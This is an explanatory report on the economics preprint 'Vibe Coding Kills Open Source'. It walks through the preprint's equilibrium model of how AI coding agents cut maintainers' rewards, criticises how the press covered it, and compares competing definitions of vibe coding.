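# How the tech press received and criticised the preprint "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

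## What the preprint argues

Open-source software (OSS) is software whose code anyone may use, change and share under a licence. Much of it is published as packages, which are pieces of reusable code that other programs import. A program depends on the packages it imports, and those packages usually depend on others. In *After the vibe-code revolution, who’s going to pick up the garbage*, a Financial Times magazine article of July 2026, Sam Learner reports that the newspaper's own app depends on more than 2,000 packages.

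Maintainers keep an open-source project working by fixing bugs, answering users, reviewing changes that outsiders propose, and adapting the code when the devices and browsers around it change. Some projects have large teams and others have almost nobody. The maintainers of cURL, a program that handles requests for data between machines on the internet, estimate that its core component has more than 20 billion installations, but only one person, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time.

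Users can usually take the code without paying, so a maintainer's reward has to come from elsewhere. A popular package can bring its author a reputation, a job offer, consulting work, donations, or customers for a paid version. A few months before his interview at the Financial Times, for example, Learner released a free tool that maps the downstream paths of rivers, and he credits its success with getting him the job. Such rewards depend on people noticing the project and who made it.

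*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI coding agents weaken this link between use and reward, and that developers will make less open-source software as a result. Its four authors are economists: Miklós Koren and Gábor Békés, of Central European University in Vienna and KRTK, a Hungarian research centre; Julian Hinz, of Bielefeld University and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy; and Aaron Lohmann, of the Kiel Institute. They submitted the paper to arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 21 January 2026. In February they also issued it as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. It is a preprint, meaning that they made it public before peer review.

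"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" uses "vibe coding" to mean building software through an AI agent that selects and assembles open-source packages. The person giving the instructions may never learn which packages the agent chose, and has no reason to read their documentation, report bugs in them or ask public questions about them. The paper calls these activities direct engagement, and many maintainers get noticed through them. A package can therefore gain users while its maintainer hears from fewer of them. The paper mainly uses a mathematical model to examine whether the gains from AI make up for that loss.

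### Developers, packages and users

Koren told Learner that the group started from standard models of international trade, in which firms make products of different quality and compete for customers. Most of the structure carries over when developers replace firms, packages replace products, and popularity replaces much of the revenue. In the resulting equilibrium model, everyone responds to what everyone else is doing, and the equations describe the point at which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. The group first solves the model for a world without AI.

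In the model, a developer pays an up-front cost, Φ, to design, build and test a program, and only then learns how good it is. The model treats quality, q, as a random draw from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are modest and a few are enormous. Real projects look rather like this. Of roughly 125 million repositories (project folders) on GitHub, where most open-source development happens, Koren and colleagues count only 10.32 million that have ever received a star, the site's mark of approval.

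The developer knows the program's quality when deciding whether to share it as an open-source package. Sharing has a separate fixed cost, τ, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep. The developer's return is the number of users multiplied by π, a reward per user that combines money, reputation and job prospects. Since better packages attract more users, the developer shares only programs above a cutoff quality. The developer weighs upkeep once, as part of τ, and the model has no later stage in which a tired maintainer abandons an established package.

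Each user then picks one package, the one that best combines quality with a fit to the user's own needs. The parameter σ measures how readily users swap one package for another. User utility, the model's measure of how well off software users are, works out as

U = q̄ · u · m_s^(1/σ)

where q̄ is the average quality of shared packages, m_s is the number of them, and u is how much a person gets out of a package of given quality. A larger number of packages counts in users' favour because it makes a close match more likely. AI will enter through u.

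The number of users is fixed and each uses one package, so developers as a group collect the same total reward, π, however many of them there are. With the authors' preferred parameter values, half of it goes on the costs of sharing and half on the costs of building. The number of shared packages is therefore exactly proportional to the reward per user, so halving π halves the number of shared packages. The number of developers who start a project, which economists call entry, doesn't affect this. More entrants produce more good programs, but they also compete for the same users, and the cutoff rises by just enough to keep the number of shared packages the same. Extra entry therefore improves the packages without adding to their number. The two effects cancel exactly because of the Pareto assumption.

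There is also a feedback loop, because developers are users too. They build new software out of existing packages, so more and better packages make the next program cheaper to build. The authors call this the software-begets-software effect. Its strength depends on β, the weight of existing software relative to human labour in making new software. At the paper's parameter values, a 1 per cent rise in the reward per user raises entry by 1.25 per cent. The loop works just as well in reverse, so the authors expect it to speed up a decline.

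In the preprint's model, developers produce too little open source even without AI, because they weigh their costs against their own reward, which is far smaller than the benefit to users. Koren and colleagues put development costs at about 0.1 per cent of user utility. Anything that cuts the reward further worsens this shortage.

### What an AI agent changes

AI gives the user a second decision. Having picked a package, the user can work with it directly, reading the documentation and visiting the project's website, or leave it to an AI agent. The parameter ζ (zeta) is the productivity of the agent route compared with direct use, which counts as 1. People differ in which route suits them, and θ (theta) measures how easily they switch between the two. The vibe-coding share, v, is the fraction of users who reach a package through an agent:

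v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

If agents are useless, ζ and v are both 0. If they are as good as direct use, half of all users choose them. With θ = 3, an agent about a third more productive than direct use attracts 70 per cent of users, and one twice as productive attracts 89 per cent. A higher θ makes adoption rise more steeply, so a small improvement in the tools can lead a large share of users to switch in a short time.

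This has two effects on the supply of open source, and they pull in opposite directions.

One effect described in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" is that software becomes cheaper to build. Access to an AI coding agent makes a package more useful on average, by a factor of u = (1−v)^(−1/θ), or about 1.49 when v is 0.7 and θ is 3. Users benefit directly. Developers benefit because they use packages to build their own, and the paper estimates that their development costs fall by about 12 per cent as a result. On its own, this effect would bring in more developers.

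The other effect is the loss of engagement. Here the authors make the assumption on which the pessimistic result depends:

π = π̄(1−v)

The reward per user equals its old level, π̄, multiplied by the share of users who still come directly. If 70 per cent of users go through agents, the average reward per user falls to 30 per cent of its old level. Elsewhere, the authors define a "vibe discount", ρ, as the fraction of the usage-dependent reward that disappears when a user switches to an agent. The equation above sets ρ at 1, so the maintainer gets no reward from a user who switches.

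That is a strong assumption, and it is slightly at odds with the preprint's own list of how maintainers benefit, which includes download counts as a source of reputation. An agent that installs a package adds to those counts just as a person does. The assumption fits much better where a maintainer earns a living from consulting enquiries that begin on a documentation page.

### If only developers use AI

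Before applying the assumption, the authors work out a short-run case in which developers build with AI but users still deal with projects directly. The reward per user then stays at π̄, so the only remaining effect of AI is to make building cheaper.

Entry rises. Average quality also rises, because a larger pool of programs competes for the same users and the cutoff for sharing goes up. The number of shared packages stays the same because it depends on the reward and the cost of sharing, which have not changed. Users in this case get no help from agents themselves, so their utility rises only by as much as average quality does.

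With more projects and no more packages, the fraction of projects that developers share has to fall. Koren and colleagues connect the unshared remainder with complaints about AI slop, the low-quality AI-generated code, bug reports and contributions that take up maintainers' time, and they cite Stenberg's estimate that slop made up 20 per cent of the security reports cURL received in 2025. The connection is loose, because an unshared program in the model burdens only its author, whereas a report of an invented security flaw takes up hours of a volunteer's time. That burden would fit most naturally in τ, the cost of sharing and upkeep, which the model holds constant. If slop raised τ, the number of shared packages would fall even in the short run.

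The short-run case separates two easily confused effects of AI. In this model, developers who write code with AI help open source, and all the damage comes from users who stop engaging with projects directly.

The line between developers and users is less tidy than the words suggest, though. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" explains that the "final user" in its model is often a programmer building a one-off script, a data pipeline or an internal tool from existing packages. This person counts as a user because they publish no package of their own. A professional programmer can therefore be a developer in the model's sense one day and a user the next, and the long-run result holds only if a good deal of the work done as a user goes through agents.

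### If users switch as well

In the long-run case, users turn to agents too and π falls according to π̄(1−v), so both effects apply. The table gives the paper's formulas for the two cases as ratios to the world without AI, so a value above 1 means a rise and a value below 1 means a fall. In the formulas, η is 1 − β/γ, where γ describes how unequal projects are in quality (a lower γ means a few projects are further ahead of the rest).

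| Measure | Short run: only developers use AI | Long run: users switch too |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | (1−v)^(−β/(θη)) | (1−v)^(1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η) |
| Shared packages | 1 | 1−v |
| Average quality | (1−v)^(−β/(θγη)) | (1−v)^(β(1/σ − 1/θ)/(γη)) |
| User utility | (1−v)^(−β/(θγη)) | (1−v)^(1/σ − 1/θ + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/(γη)) |

Under the preprint's restrictions on the parameters, every value in the right-hand column is below 1 whenever v is above 0. Fewer developers start projects, they share fewer packages, the average package is worse, and users are worse off even though each package is easier to use. As v approaches 1, all four values approach zero.

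The example below uses v = 0.7, as Koren and colleagues do in their own illustrations. It also uses their values of β = 1/3, γ = 3, σ = 1.5 and θ = 3, which they draw partly from GitHub data and partly from research on other markets. The percentages are this report's own calculations from the paper's equations.

| Measure | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | +16% | −74% |
| Shared packages | no change | −70% |
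| Average quality | +5% | −5% |
| User utility | +5% | −36% |

The 70 per cent fall in shared packages comes entirely from the assumption about rewards. The number of packages is proportional to π, which falls by 70 per cent because v is 0.7.

The loss of reward alone would cut entry by 78 per cent, more than the 70 per cent fall in the reward, because having fewer packages to build on makes new software more expensive to develop, which deters more developers. The agents' help with building reduces the fall in entry to 74 per cent. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" describes the two effects as competing, but at these values the loss of reward has a much larger effect.

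In the model, agents' help with building software eventually makes it more expensive to build, which is probably the model's least obvious result. In the short-run case, the cost of developing a program falls by about 14 per cent. In the long-run case, it rises by about 16 per cent because the software-begets-software loop runs in reverse, and developers' agents, though good at assembling packages, have far fewer to assemble.

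User utility falls to 64 per cent of its original level, a much smaller drop than that in the number of packages. Three changes multiply together to give this figure. The agents make each package about 49 per cent more useful, the loss of variety alone would cut utility by 55 per cent, and the drop in average quality cuts it by another 5 per cent. Most of the harm to users therefore comes from having fewer packages to choose from, and the size of that harm depends on how well one package can replace another, which σ measures.

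The results depend heavily on the size of v. At v = 0.3, the same equations give a 33 per cent fall in entry and a fall of about 13 per cent in user utility. At v = 0.9, the falls are about 93 and 58 per cent. There is no tipping point at which open source suddenly collapses as v rises. Any abrupt change would have to come from a jump in v, which can happen when agents overtake direct use.

### Why users lose

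The more surprising half of the result, that users end up worse off, depends on a separate assumption. Agents raise utility by a factor of (1−v)^(−1/θ), while the loss of packages multiplies it by (1−v)^(1/σ), which lowers it. The loss outweighs the gain only if θ is greater than σ, that is, if people switch between direct and agent use of the same package more readily than between packages. If θ were smaller than σ, user utility and average quality would both rise with v, even as the number of packages shrank.

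Koren and colleagues defend the ordering by arguing that both routes lead to the same package with the same functions, while two different packages may do quite different things. This seems reasonable. They also point to how quickly programmers have adopted AI tools, but this is weaker support, as they partly concede. People may switch quickly because the two routes are much alike (a high θ) or because agents are much better (a high ζ). In the first case, the switch benefits users only a little but harms maintainers just as much as in the second. In the second, the benefit is large and makes up for more of the harm. Adoption figures alone don't show which explanation is right, and the authors call the distinction crucial for predicting what happens to open source.

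With v held at 0.7, raising θ to 4, the other value the preprint uses, increases the fall in user utility from 36 to 43 per cent. Lowering θ to 2, which is outside the preprint's range, reduces the fall to 20 per cent. The fall in entry stays between 72 and 75 per cent across these values. A reader who doubts the preprint's account of how people choose between agents and direct use therefore has grounds to doubt its estimate of harm to users. The estimate of how much open source disappears depends instead on the assumption about rewards.

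"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" contradicts its own equations in a couple of places. The introduction states that vibe coding raises the quality threshold for sharing in the long run, but in the equations the threshold falls, by about 5 per cent in the example. It has to fall along with average quality, which in the model is always a fixed multiple of the threshold. Both fall because entry drops by more than the reward does, so each remaining developer faces less competition and a slightly weaker program becomes worth sharing. The paper also states that a higher cost of sharing increases entry, while its formula has it reducing entry. Neither slip affects the long-run formulas, but anyone who relies on the introduction alone will misunderstand why quality falls.

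### The condition in the abstract

In the abstract, Koren and colleagues write that open source shrinks and users lose "when OSS is monetized only through direct user engagement". The title omits this condition. In the body of the paper, the authors express it as the equation π = π̄(1−v) and label it the "traditional business model". Their most drastic statements, including that the open-source ecosystem cannot survive widespread AI adoption, apply to that case.

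"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" does not claim that all open source works this way. A separate section allows for income that does not depend on how people reach the software, such as enterprise licences and foundation grants, and for agent users who bring in less than the full reward. There the authors calculate how far the reward per user could fall before entry dropped below its old level, and they suggest that AI companies pay maintainers according to use. They describe the paper as a call to action and reject the label "doom prophecy".

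How much of the forecast applies to a project therefore depends on who pays for the work. A lone developer who finds consulting clients through a documentation site is close to the case in the equations. If a company pays a team's salaries because its own products need the package, the team's reward might hardly change even if v reached 0.9.

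## Who covered it and what they reported

The Register, a British technology news site, interviewed Koren about the preprint within a week of its submission. PC Gamer reused his answers on 28 January in *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper*, bringing them to gamers who may not know what a package maintainer is.

Koren was milder in the interview than in the preprint's title. He said high-quality projects could still thrive and large ones wouldn't disappear overnight. He was more worried about new projects, which might never attract their first users, and about maintainers of marginally successful ones, who might lose heart and stop. He mentioned the "random person in Nebraska" from an xkcd comic in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on one small block that this person has maintained without thanks since 2003.

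The preprint's equations support what he said about good projects, perhaps more strongly than he suggested. In the model, a developer's total return is τ(q/q₀)^σ, where q is the package's quality and q₀ is the cutoff quality for sharing. If 70 per cent of users go through agents and the other parameters keep the preprint's values, the cutoff falls by about 5 per cent, and a package of unchanged quality brings its maintainer about 8 per cent more than before AI. Each user brings only 30 per cent of the old reward, but 70 per cent of the rival packages have disappeared, so the package has about 3.6 times as many users.

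In the model, nobody abandons an established package, so it has no equivalent of the person in Nebraska who gives up. Koren's remark about tired maintainers is a sensible guess from someone who has thought about the subject, but the model provides no evidence for it.

He also argued that human attention to open-source producers is already shrinking, and cited a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that its model Claude writes 70 to 90 per cent of the company's code. This inference is loose, because a programmer can generate most of a program and still read the documentation for the libraries it uses.

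PC Gamer took two sentences from the preprint's abstract and added the case of Tailwind Labs, which makes a free framework for styling web pages and had just laid off three employees. The company's chief executive blamed the "brutal impact" of AI. Traffic to the documentation, where people found out about the company's paid products, had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023, although the framework was more popular than ever. The case gave readers a concrete example of the argument, but PC Gamer was quoting a statement the chief executive had already made.

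### Summaries and a second interview

Hackaday, a site for electronics and programming hobbyists, published *How Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source* on 2 February. The next day, a user posted the article to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where the preprint already had a thread from January with 285 comments. Many programmers had therefore argued about the preprint before they saw most of the press coverage.

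Hackaday's writer adopted the preprint's argument about lost attention. When fewer people visit a project's website, the project has fewer chances to promote paid plans, sponsorship or a community forum. The article also says that language models tend to pick the libraries most common in their training data, while a programmer looking around might have found something newer. The preprint's model leaves this out, because its users pick a package before deciding whether to let an agent handle it. If Hackaday is right about how agents choose, new packages are worse off than the preprint's model predicts, and Koren's worry about projects that never get their first users becomes more serious.

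Much of the rest of the article is about AI coding in general. The writer cites a 2024 report that code written with GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had 41 per cent more bugs, a 2025 finding that chatbots reduced productivity by 19 per cent, and complaints that chatbots weaken their users' thinking. None of this comes from the preprint's argument, and it fits that argument badly, because Koren and colleagues expect damage from agents that are good enough for people to prefer them.

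Under the preprint's formulas, an agent 19 per cent less productive than direct use, Hackaday's figure, would still attract about 35 per cent of users (ζ = 0.81, with θ = 3), because people differ in what suits them. Entry would fall by about 38 per cent, roughly half the fall at a vibe-coding share of 70 per cent, so in this model bad tools do less harm to open source than good ones. The bug and productivity figures also describe the tools of 2024 and 2025, and they are a poor guide to the agents programmers were using by the end of 2026.

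In the comments, two Hackaday readers offered anecdotes that covered some of what the article left out. One, a programmer for more than 30 years, wrote that AI had made it possible to finish a first open-source project, which fits the preprint's prediction that entry becomes easier. Another uses AI for troubleshooting and still runs into bugs in libraries, which he can report as before. Under part of the preprint's argument, such a user would count as lost to the maintainer.

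On 3 February Slashdot, where readers discuss short summaries of technology news, ran an item based directly on the preprint. It covers more of the economics than the other short reports. It describes how downloads of Tailwind's framework rose while its documentation traffic and revenue fell, and how the feedback loop between old and new software can run in reverse. It also reports that keeping open source at its present size would require agent users to contribute at least 84 per cent of what direct users bring in. The item says that maintainers make their money through documentation visits, bug reports and community interaction, and presents this as a general fact about open source.

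Several of the 106 comments disputed that sentence. The user Luthair thought the description fitted only a minority of open source, since support contracts and contributions from companies were much more common. Another user, allo, had hardly ever seen an advertisement on a documentation page and wondered what the authors were talking about. Himmy32 replied that small projects far outnumber large ones and often depend on donation links or on advertisements in their documentation. The summary had left out the condition they were arguing over, which the abstract states explicitly.

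The user CAIMLAS called the claim that vibe coding kills open source "simply wrong", but the same comment is useful evidence for the preprint's argument. CAIMLAS described copying two libraries and altering them for personal use without offering the changes back, assuming the maintainers wouldn't want them. The maintainers could find the public copies if they looked, but they would otherwise hear nothing from this user, which is close to the loss of contact that the preprint describes.

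Dataconomy's *Research: Vibe coding AI threatens open source ecosystem*, also from 3 February, covered both sides of the argument: AI makes existing code easier to use and build on, but it weakens maintainers' incentives.

404 Media, a technology news site owned by its journalists, interviewed Koren. He told the site that vibe coding can't last without open source, because nobody can freeze the existing stock of software and keep relying on it. 404 Media's article, *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*, opens by stating that this is happening faster than anyone predicted. The preprint documents how quickly programmers adopted AI tools, but it derives the decline of open source from a model that compares the world before and after adoption and has no dates.

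SoylentNews, a volunteer-run discussion site, repeated the 404 Media report, as did SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought*. SlashGear kept Koren's words but changed the argument. It credited the authors with finding that AI mines open-source repositories and contributes nothing new, and warned that future models will run out of human-written material to learn from. In the preprint, open source shrinks because maintainers lose their rewards, which would happen even if AI companies had all the training data they wanted.

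The report on heise, a German IT news site, follows the preprint more closely. In *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, Masiero explains that AI lowers the cost of development but reduces user engagement, and he quotes the preprint's description of a race between these two channels. He also takes the Tailwind figures from the preprint, including an almost 80 per cent fall in revenue. His standfirst, on making open source available only for a fee, goes further than his text, which presents a paid model as one of several possible solutions.

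PC Gamer, Slashdot and heise all mention Tailwind. Because they describe the same company's experience, their accounts don't establish a pattern across many companies. Masiero calls Tailwind one of many affected projects but doesn't name another that has lost money.

Tech Newsday's *Study warns AI “vibe coding” could weaken open-source software* (9 February 2026) is worded more cautiously than most coverage. It says that vibe coding raises productivity in the short term, then describes how users disengage from projects, for example by no longer reading documentation or filing bug reports.

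TechCentral, a South African technology news site, wrote for companies that depend on open-source software and may not realise they are exposed. It included a developer's view that anyone good at the job wants to write maintainable code. This differs from the preprint's concern, since a company can have maintainable code and still depend on a package whose author has lost interest. TechCentral also wrote that the researchers "found" that vibe coding makes developers engage less deeply with documentation, libraries and other developers, but this is an assumption of the preprint's model.

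### The Financial Times article and its retellings

Coverage picked up again in July, with Learner's magazine article in the Financial Times of 11 July. Golem, another German IT site, republished it under a different headline, *Who cleans up after the vibe-coding party?*, crediting the newspaper. So the article that readers of Tildes, a discussion site, were quoting under that title is the Financial Times piece.

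Learner had a third interview with Koren, who asked why a developer who wants to be popular among humans should write something that only machines use. Unlike PC Gamer, Hackaday, Slashdot and heise, the article also reports experiments with six coding models. According to Learner, the researchers found that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. These experiments test the preprint's central assumption more directly than a single company's experience does.

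The article goes well beyond the preprint. Learner interviewed eight other people:

- Daniel Stenberg of cURL
- Steve Ruiz, the creator of the digital whiteboard tldraw, who has closed the project to outside contributions
- Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language
- Rich Harris, who created the web framework Svelte
- Josh Comeau, who sells programming courses and had a third of his usual enrolments for the latest one
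- Johannes Wachs, a researcher who studies how much new code AI writes
- Karen Sandler, who directs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a group that defends free software
- Prashanth Chandrasekar, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow

Most of the maintainers among them were less worried about losing users than about the flood of poor contributions from people using AI. Learner treats this as a separate problem from the one in the preprint, and he is right to, because the two call for different responses. A project can refuse outside contributions, as Ruiz did, but this won't bring back users who have stopped visiting.

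His account of the flood was already dated when it appeared. He opens with cURL, where worthless AI-written reports led Stenberg in January to end the bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. By April, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted on his blog, Stenberg was describing less slop but lots of reports, many of them really good, which took him hours a day. The only hint of this in the article comes near the end, where Stenberg remarks that AI tools are much better at finding problems than at fixing them.

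By October, Stenberg (2026) had stopped using the word "slop" for AI-assisted vulnerability reports. He wrote in *ignore the slop* that they are typically accurate, though much too wordy. This partly answers the complaint that maintainers are wasting their time on false alarms, but somebody still has to read each report and fix the flaw.

The older account was still circulating on 13 July, when NetEase, a Chinese internet company, published a retelling of the Financial Times article by 小爪 (2026), *AI写代码写嗨了，开源社区先扛不住* (roughly, "AI is having a great time writing code, and the open-source community is the first to buckle"). It added figures from Stenberg's January blog post. The bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019, and fewer than 5 per cent of reports in 2025 were genuine. The retelling also omits the change that Stenberg described in April.

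The Chinese article covers the preprint in a single paragraph. The article's main argument is that AI has made code easy to produce and submit but left maintainers with the work of checking it, and 小爪 wants toolmakers to compete on reducing that work. The article supports this with figures from OpenAI. By May 2026, about 81 per cent of a sample of individual users had given Codex, the company's coding agent, at least one task that would take a person more than half an hour, and about 26 per cent had given it one that would take more than eight hours. All this is relevant to open source, but readers could easily get the mistaken impression that the preprint's four economists had studied the burden of reviewing code.

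The conversation on Tildes also moved away from the preprint. Several people complained about executives who build a prototype with AI and hand it to developers as nearly finished. One commenter addressed the economists' point, asking whether the creator of Vue, a web framework, could still make a living from supporters' donations if AI kept recommending the more popular React.

### What dropped out

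A short report of the preprint's result can easily leave out the gain from AI and the condition about how maintainers earn their rewards. The table compares six of the reports on both points.

| Report | Source for the preprint's argument | Gain from AI | Condition on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer | Abstract, The Register's interview | Quoted | Quoted |
| Hackaday | Preprint | Left out | Left out |
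| Slashdot | Preprint | Left out | Only implied, by the 84 per cent figure |
| heise | Preprint | Explained | Quoted |
| Financial Times | Preprint, interview with Koren | Mentioned | Quoted |
| NetEase | Financial Times | Left out | Left out |

PC Gamer quotes the condition that open source is "monetized only through direct user engagement" without explaining it, so a reader who doesn't know how maintainers earn money can't tell how much depends on it. Masiero opens by saying that many developers are motivated solely by direct interaction with the community. He presents this as a fact about developers, but "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" assumes it in order to see what would follow.

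None of the six mentions the preprint's short-run case, in which only developers use AI and open source does better. PC Gamer and heise do report that AI raises productivity, but a reader could accept that and still think every program written with AI harms open source. In the model, only the change in users' behaviour harms it. The abstract doesn't mention the short-run case, which may be why reporters missed it.

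The original reporting on the preprint consists of three interviews with Koren, by The Register, 404 Media and the Financial Times. Only TechCentral, with a developer's view, and the Financial Times, with Learner's eight interviewees, included anyone besides the authors. Of these people, Wachs was best placed to judge the preprint, which uses his team's estimate of AI-written Python code as evidence of rapid adoption. Learner quotes him on how students learn to program and on the decline of Stack Overflow, but quotes none of the eight on whether the economists' model is any good.

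## What counts as vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described programming in which you "fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". You tell an AI model in plain language what program you want, run whatever comes back, and ask for changes if it doesn't work. The post had about 4.5 million views, according to *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on the practice (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026). By the end of 2025, Collins English Dictionary had made the term its word of the year.

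The term has taken on other meanings. This matters because the preprint's argument depends on users no longer dealing with open-source projects directly, and some kinds of "vibe coding" don't involve this change.

### Reading the code and choosing the packages

Karpathy's definition depends on whether anyone reads the code. Michels and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's version of the same boundary. In March 2025 he wrote that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood everything a language model wrote is using it only as a typing assistant.

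In their abstract, Koren and colleagues instead define vibe coding by whether an AI agent selects and assembles the packages. A programmer could read every line the agent wrote and still never visit the website of a package it imported. The introduction applies the term more loosely to the use of tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Lovable, which turn a person's intentions into working applications "with little or no manual coding".

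The equations don't match the abstract either, because in them the person picks the package and the agent only helps to use it. The reward equation requires only the loss of direct contact, and "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" could have defined vibe coding that way from the start.

Hackaday defines vibe coding as programming by asking a chatbot to write the code, whether or not the programmer understands the result. This is the broadest of these definitions.

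It is also fairly close to how many researchers now use the term. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and other sources published up to September 2026. Under their minimum definition, the developer expresses intentions mainly in natural language, and one or more language models write and revise the code. They leave out how closely the developer reads the code because their sources disagree about that. A stricter form, which they credit to Karpathy, adds that the developer reads little or none of the code line by line and judges it mainly by how the program behaves.

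Of the 239 sources that informed the review's definition, 69 per cent describe vibe coding as turning natural language into code, and 58 per cent as a practice or culture guided by feel and intuition. A third describe it as development by agents under human supervision, and 14 per cent as programming by people without training. None of the review's six categories is about who chooses the packages, which makes the preprint's abstract unusual. A journalist who looked up "vibe coding" would probably have found a definition closer to Hackaday's.

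Karpathy's meaning is still the useful one for some purposes. According to Michels and colleagues, the Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions by name. A maintainer reviewing a proposed change has good reason to care whether the contributor has read it, and much less reason to care how the contributor found a library.

### Four cases

The table applies the three definitions to four people who program with AI. Its last column is about the thing the preprint's model needs.

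| Case | Karpathy: nobody reads the code | Preprint's abstract: an agent chooses the packages | Hackaday: AI writes the code | Does a project lose contact with a user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional picks the packages and reviews every line AI writes | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, if AI replaces the documentation |
| A professional lets an agent choose the packages | Only if the code goes unread | Yes | Yes | Probably |
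| A non-programmer makes an app with an app builder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone would otherwise have used the package directly |
| An agent writes a function itself instead of importing a package | Only if the code goes unread | No | Yes | Yes, and it loses the user as well |

A professional who carefully reviews AI-generated code can still reduce the attention a maintainer gets. The reviewer reads their own program, but can ask the AI what an imported function does instead of opening the project's documentation. If the maintainer advertises consulting work there, they lose a chance to reach a client, even though Karpathy and Willison would both say this isn't vibe coding. The reviewer still knows the package's name and can report a bug in it.

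The preprint best describes professional developers who let AI choose their packages, because they used to deal with open-source projects directly and now have little reason to.

The popular image of a vibe coder is a non-programmer, but these users may not reduce maintainers' earnings. Suppose 100 people use a package directly, and another 100, who could never have programmed without AI, start using it through an app builder. The vibe-coding share is now 50 per cent, so the preprint's equation halves the reward per user. But the package has twice as many users, so its maintainer earns as much as before. The model can't represent this because it holds the number of users fixed, so everyone who arrives through an agent counts as someone who has stopped using the package directly. It would show the total reward falling by half and the number of shared packages falling too.

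That defence of app builders doesn't cover every case. A small business that makes its own booking site with Lovable may have done so instead of hiring a web developer who would have read the documentation, in which case that contact is lost.

The preprint's definition of vibe coding doesn't cover an agent that writes its own code for a job a package could have done, because the agent hasn't selected or assembled anything for that job. The preprint's model also excludes this case, since every user in it chooses a package. This is worse for the maintainer than ordinary vibe coding, because the package isn't even downloaded. But it may be better for users, since a missing package matters less if an agent can replace it. The more often agents do this, the less the preprint's estimate of harm to users applies.

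### What the adoption figures measure

Koren and colleagues blur their own definition when they turn to evidence. They cite three figures to show how quickly AI coding has spread:

- By October 2024, AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, and engineers then reviewed and accepted it.
- In September 2025, Dario Amodei made the remark that Koren later cited to The Register, putting Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 70 to 90 per cent.
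- By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29 to 30 per cent of the Python functions that US contributors published on GitHub, according to an estimate by Simone Daniotti and colleagues from the work of 170,000 developers.

All three measure who, or what, wrote the code, not how many users of a package have stopped dealing with the project behind it. Google's engineers review what AI writes, so the company's figure doesn't describe vibe coding in Karpathy's sense, and it doesn't show who chose the packages. The figure has since risen. Michels and colleagues report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75 per cent in 2026, with engineers still approving the code. They treat it as a measure of adoption, separate from any effect on productivity.

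Koren and colleagues use the Python and Anthropic figures as evidence that users switch readily between direct use and agents. They write that vibe coding went "from near-zero to majority usage within two years". Of the three figures, only Amodei's is above half, and it comes from a company that makes the tool. The preprint also cites research in which experienced developers use agents as assistants but keep control of design and implementation. These developers may well belong in the developers-only case, in which AI helps open source.

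So if AI writes three quarters of a company's code, the vibe-coding share, in the model's sense, could be 75 per cent, 10 per cent or zero.

The same substitution affects θ, which measures how easily people switch between direct use and agents. Koren and colleagues set it at 3 or 4 based partly on experiments in which AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by 26 to 56 per cent. The higher figure comes from an exercise in which developers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and the lower from a field study of how many tasks developers completed each week. These experiments measured how much more programmers produced with an AI assistant, but the model requires an estimate of how much more people get out of a package when they use it through an agent.

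The share of AI-written code can reasonably be defended as a rough guide to how much contact developers have lost with the packages they use. An agent that writes a whole feature often also imports the packages, works out how to use them and answers questions about them, so a person who has delegated the coding has probably delegated much of the reading too.

This defence is stronger for 2026 than for the years the preprint's figures describe. Two of the three figures are from 2024, before Karpathy's post and before Anthropic released Claude Code. Much of the AI assistance available then completed lines or blocks that a programmer had already begun, and a programmer who accepts a completed line has usually chosen the library already. By 2026, according to Michels and colleagues, agents at the payments company Stripe were producing more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contained no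 human-written code.

The two kinds of figure can still differ widely. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4 per cent of GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in February. That is far below the 29 to 30 per cent that Daniotti's group had estimated for AI-written Python more than a year earlier, though METR's figure covers only one agent and the total for all agents must be higher.

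AI's share of the code can also understate how many visits maintainers lose. Someone who types every line by hand but asks a chatbot about a library adds nothing to that share, yet the maintainer still loses a visit to the library's documentation.

### The bug count and the slowdown

Hackaday presents its two main figures, 41 per cent more bugs and a 19 per cent loss of productivity, as findings about vibe coding. Neither figure comes from a study of vibe coding in Karpathy's sense or in the sense used in the preprint's abstract.

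The bug figure comes from Uplevel's *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?*, which Visual Studio Magazine covered in September 2024 in *Another Report Weighs In on GitHub Copilot Dev Productivity*. Uplevel, which sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams, compared 351 developers who had access to Copilot with 434 similar developers who didn't. It used records from early 2023, before the first group got access, and from early 2024. The bug rate rose by 41 per cent among those with access, while the number of changes they submitted stayed about the same.

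Uplevel knew who had access to Copilot but not who used it, and it describes its results as observational, not causal. According to IT Brew's *Why AI coding assistants might not help devs much* (2024), Uplevel counted bugs detected during review. Someone was therefore still checking the code, about ten months before Karpathy wrote about forgetting that the code exists.

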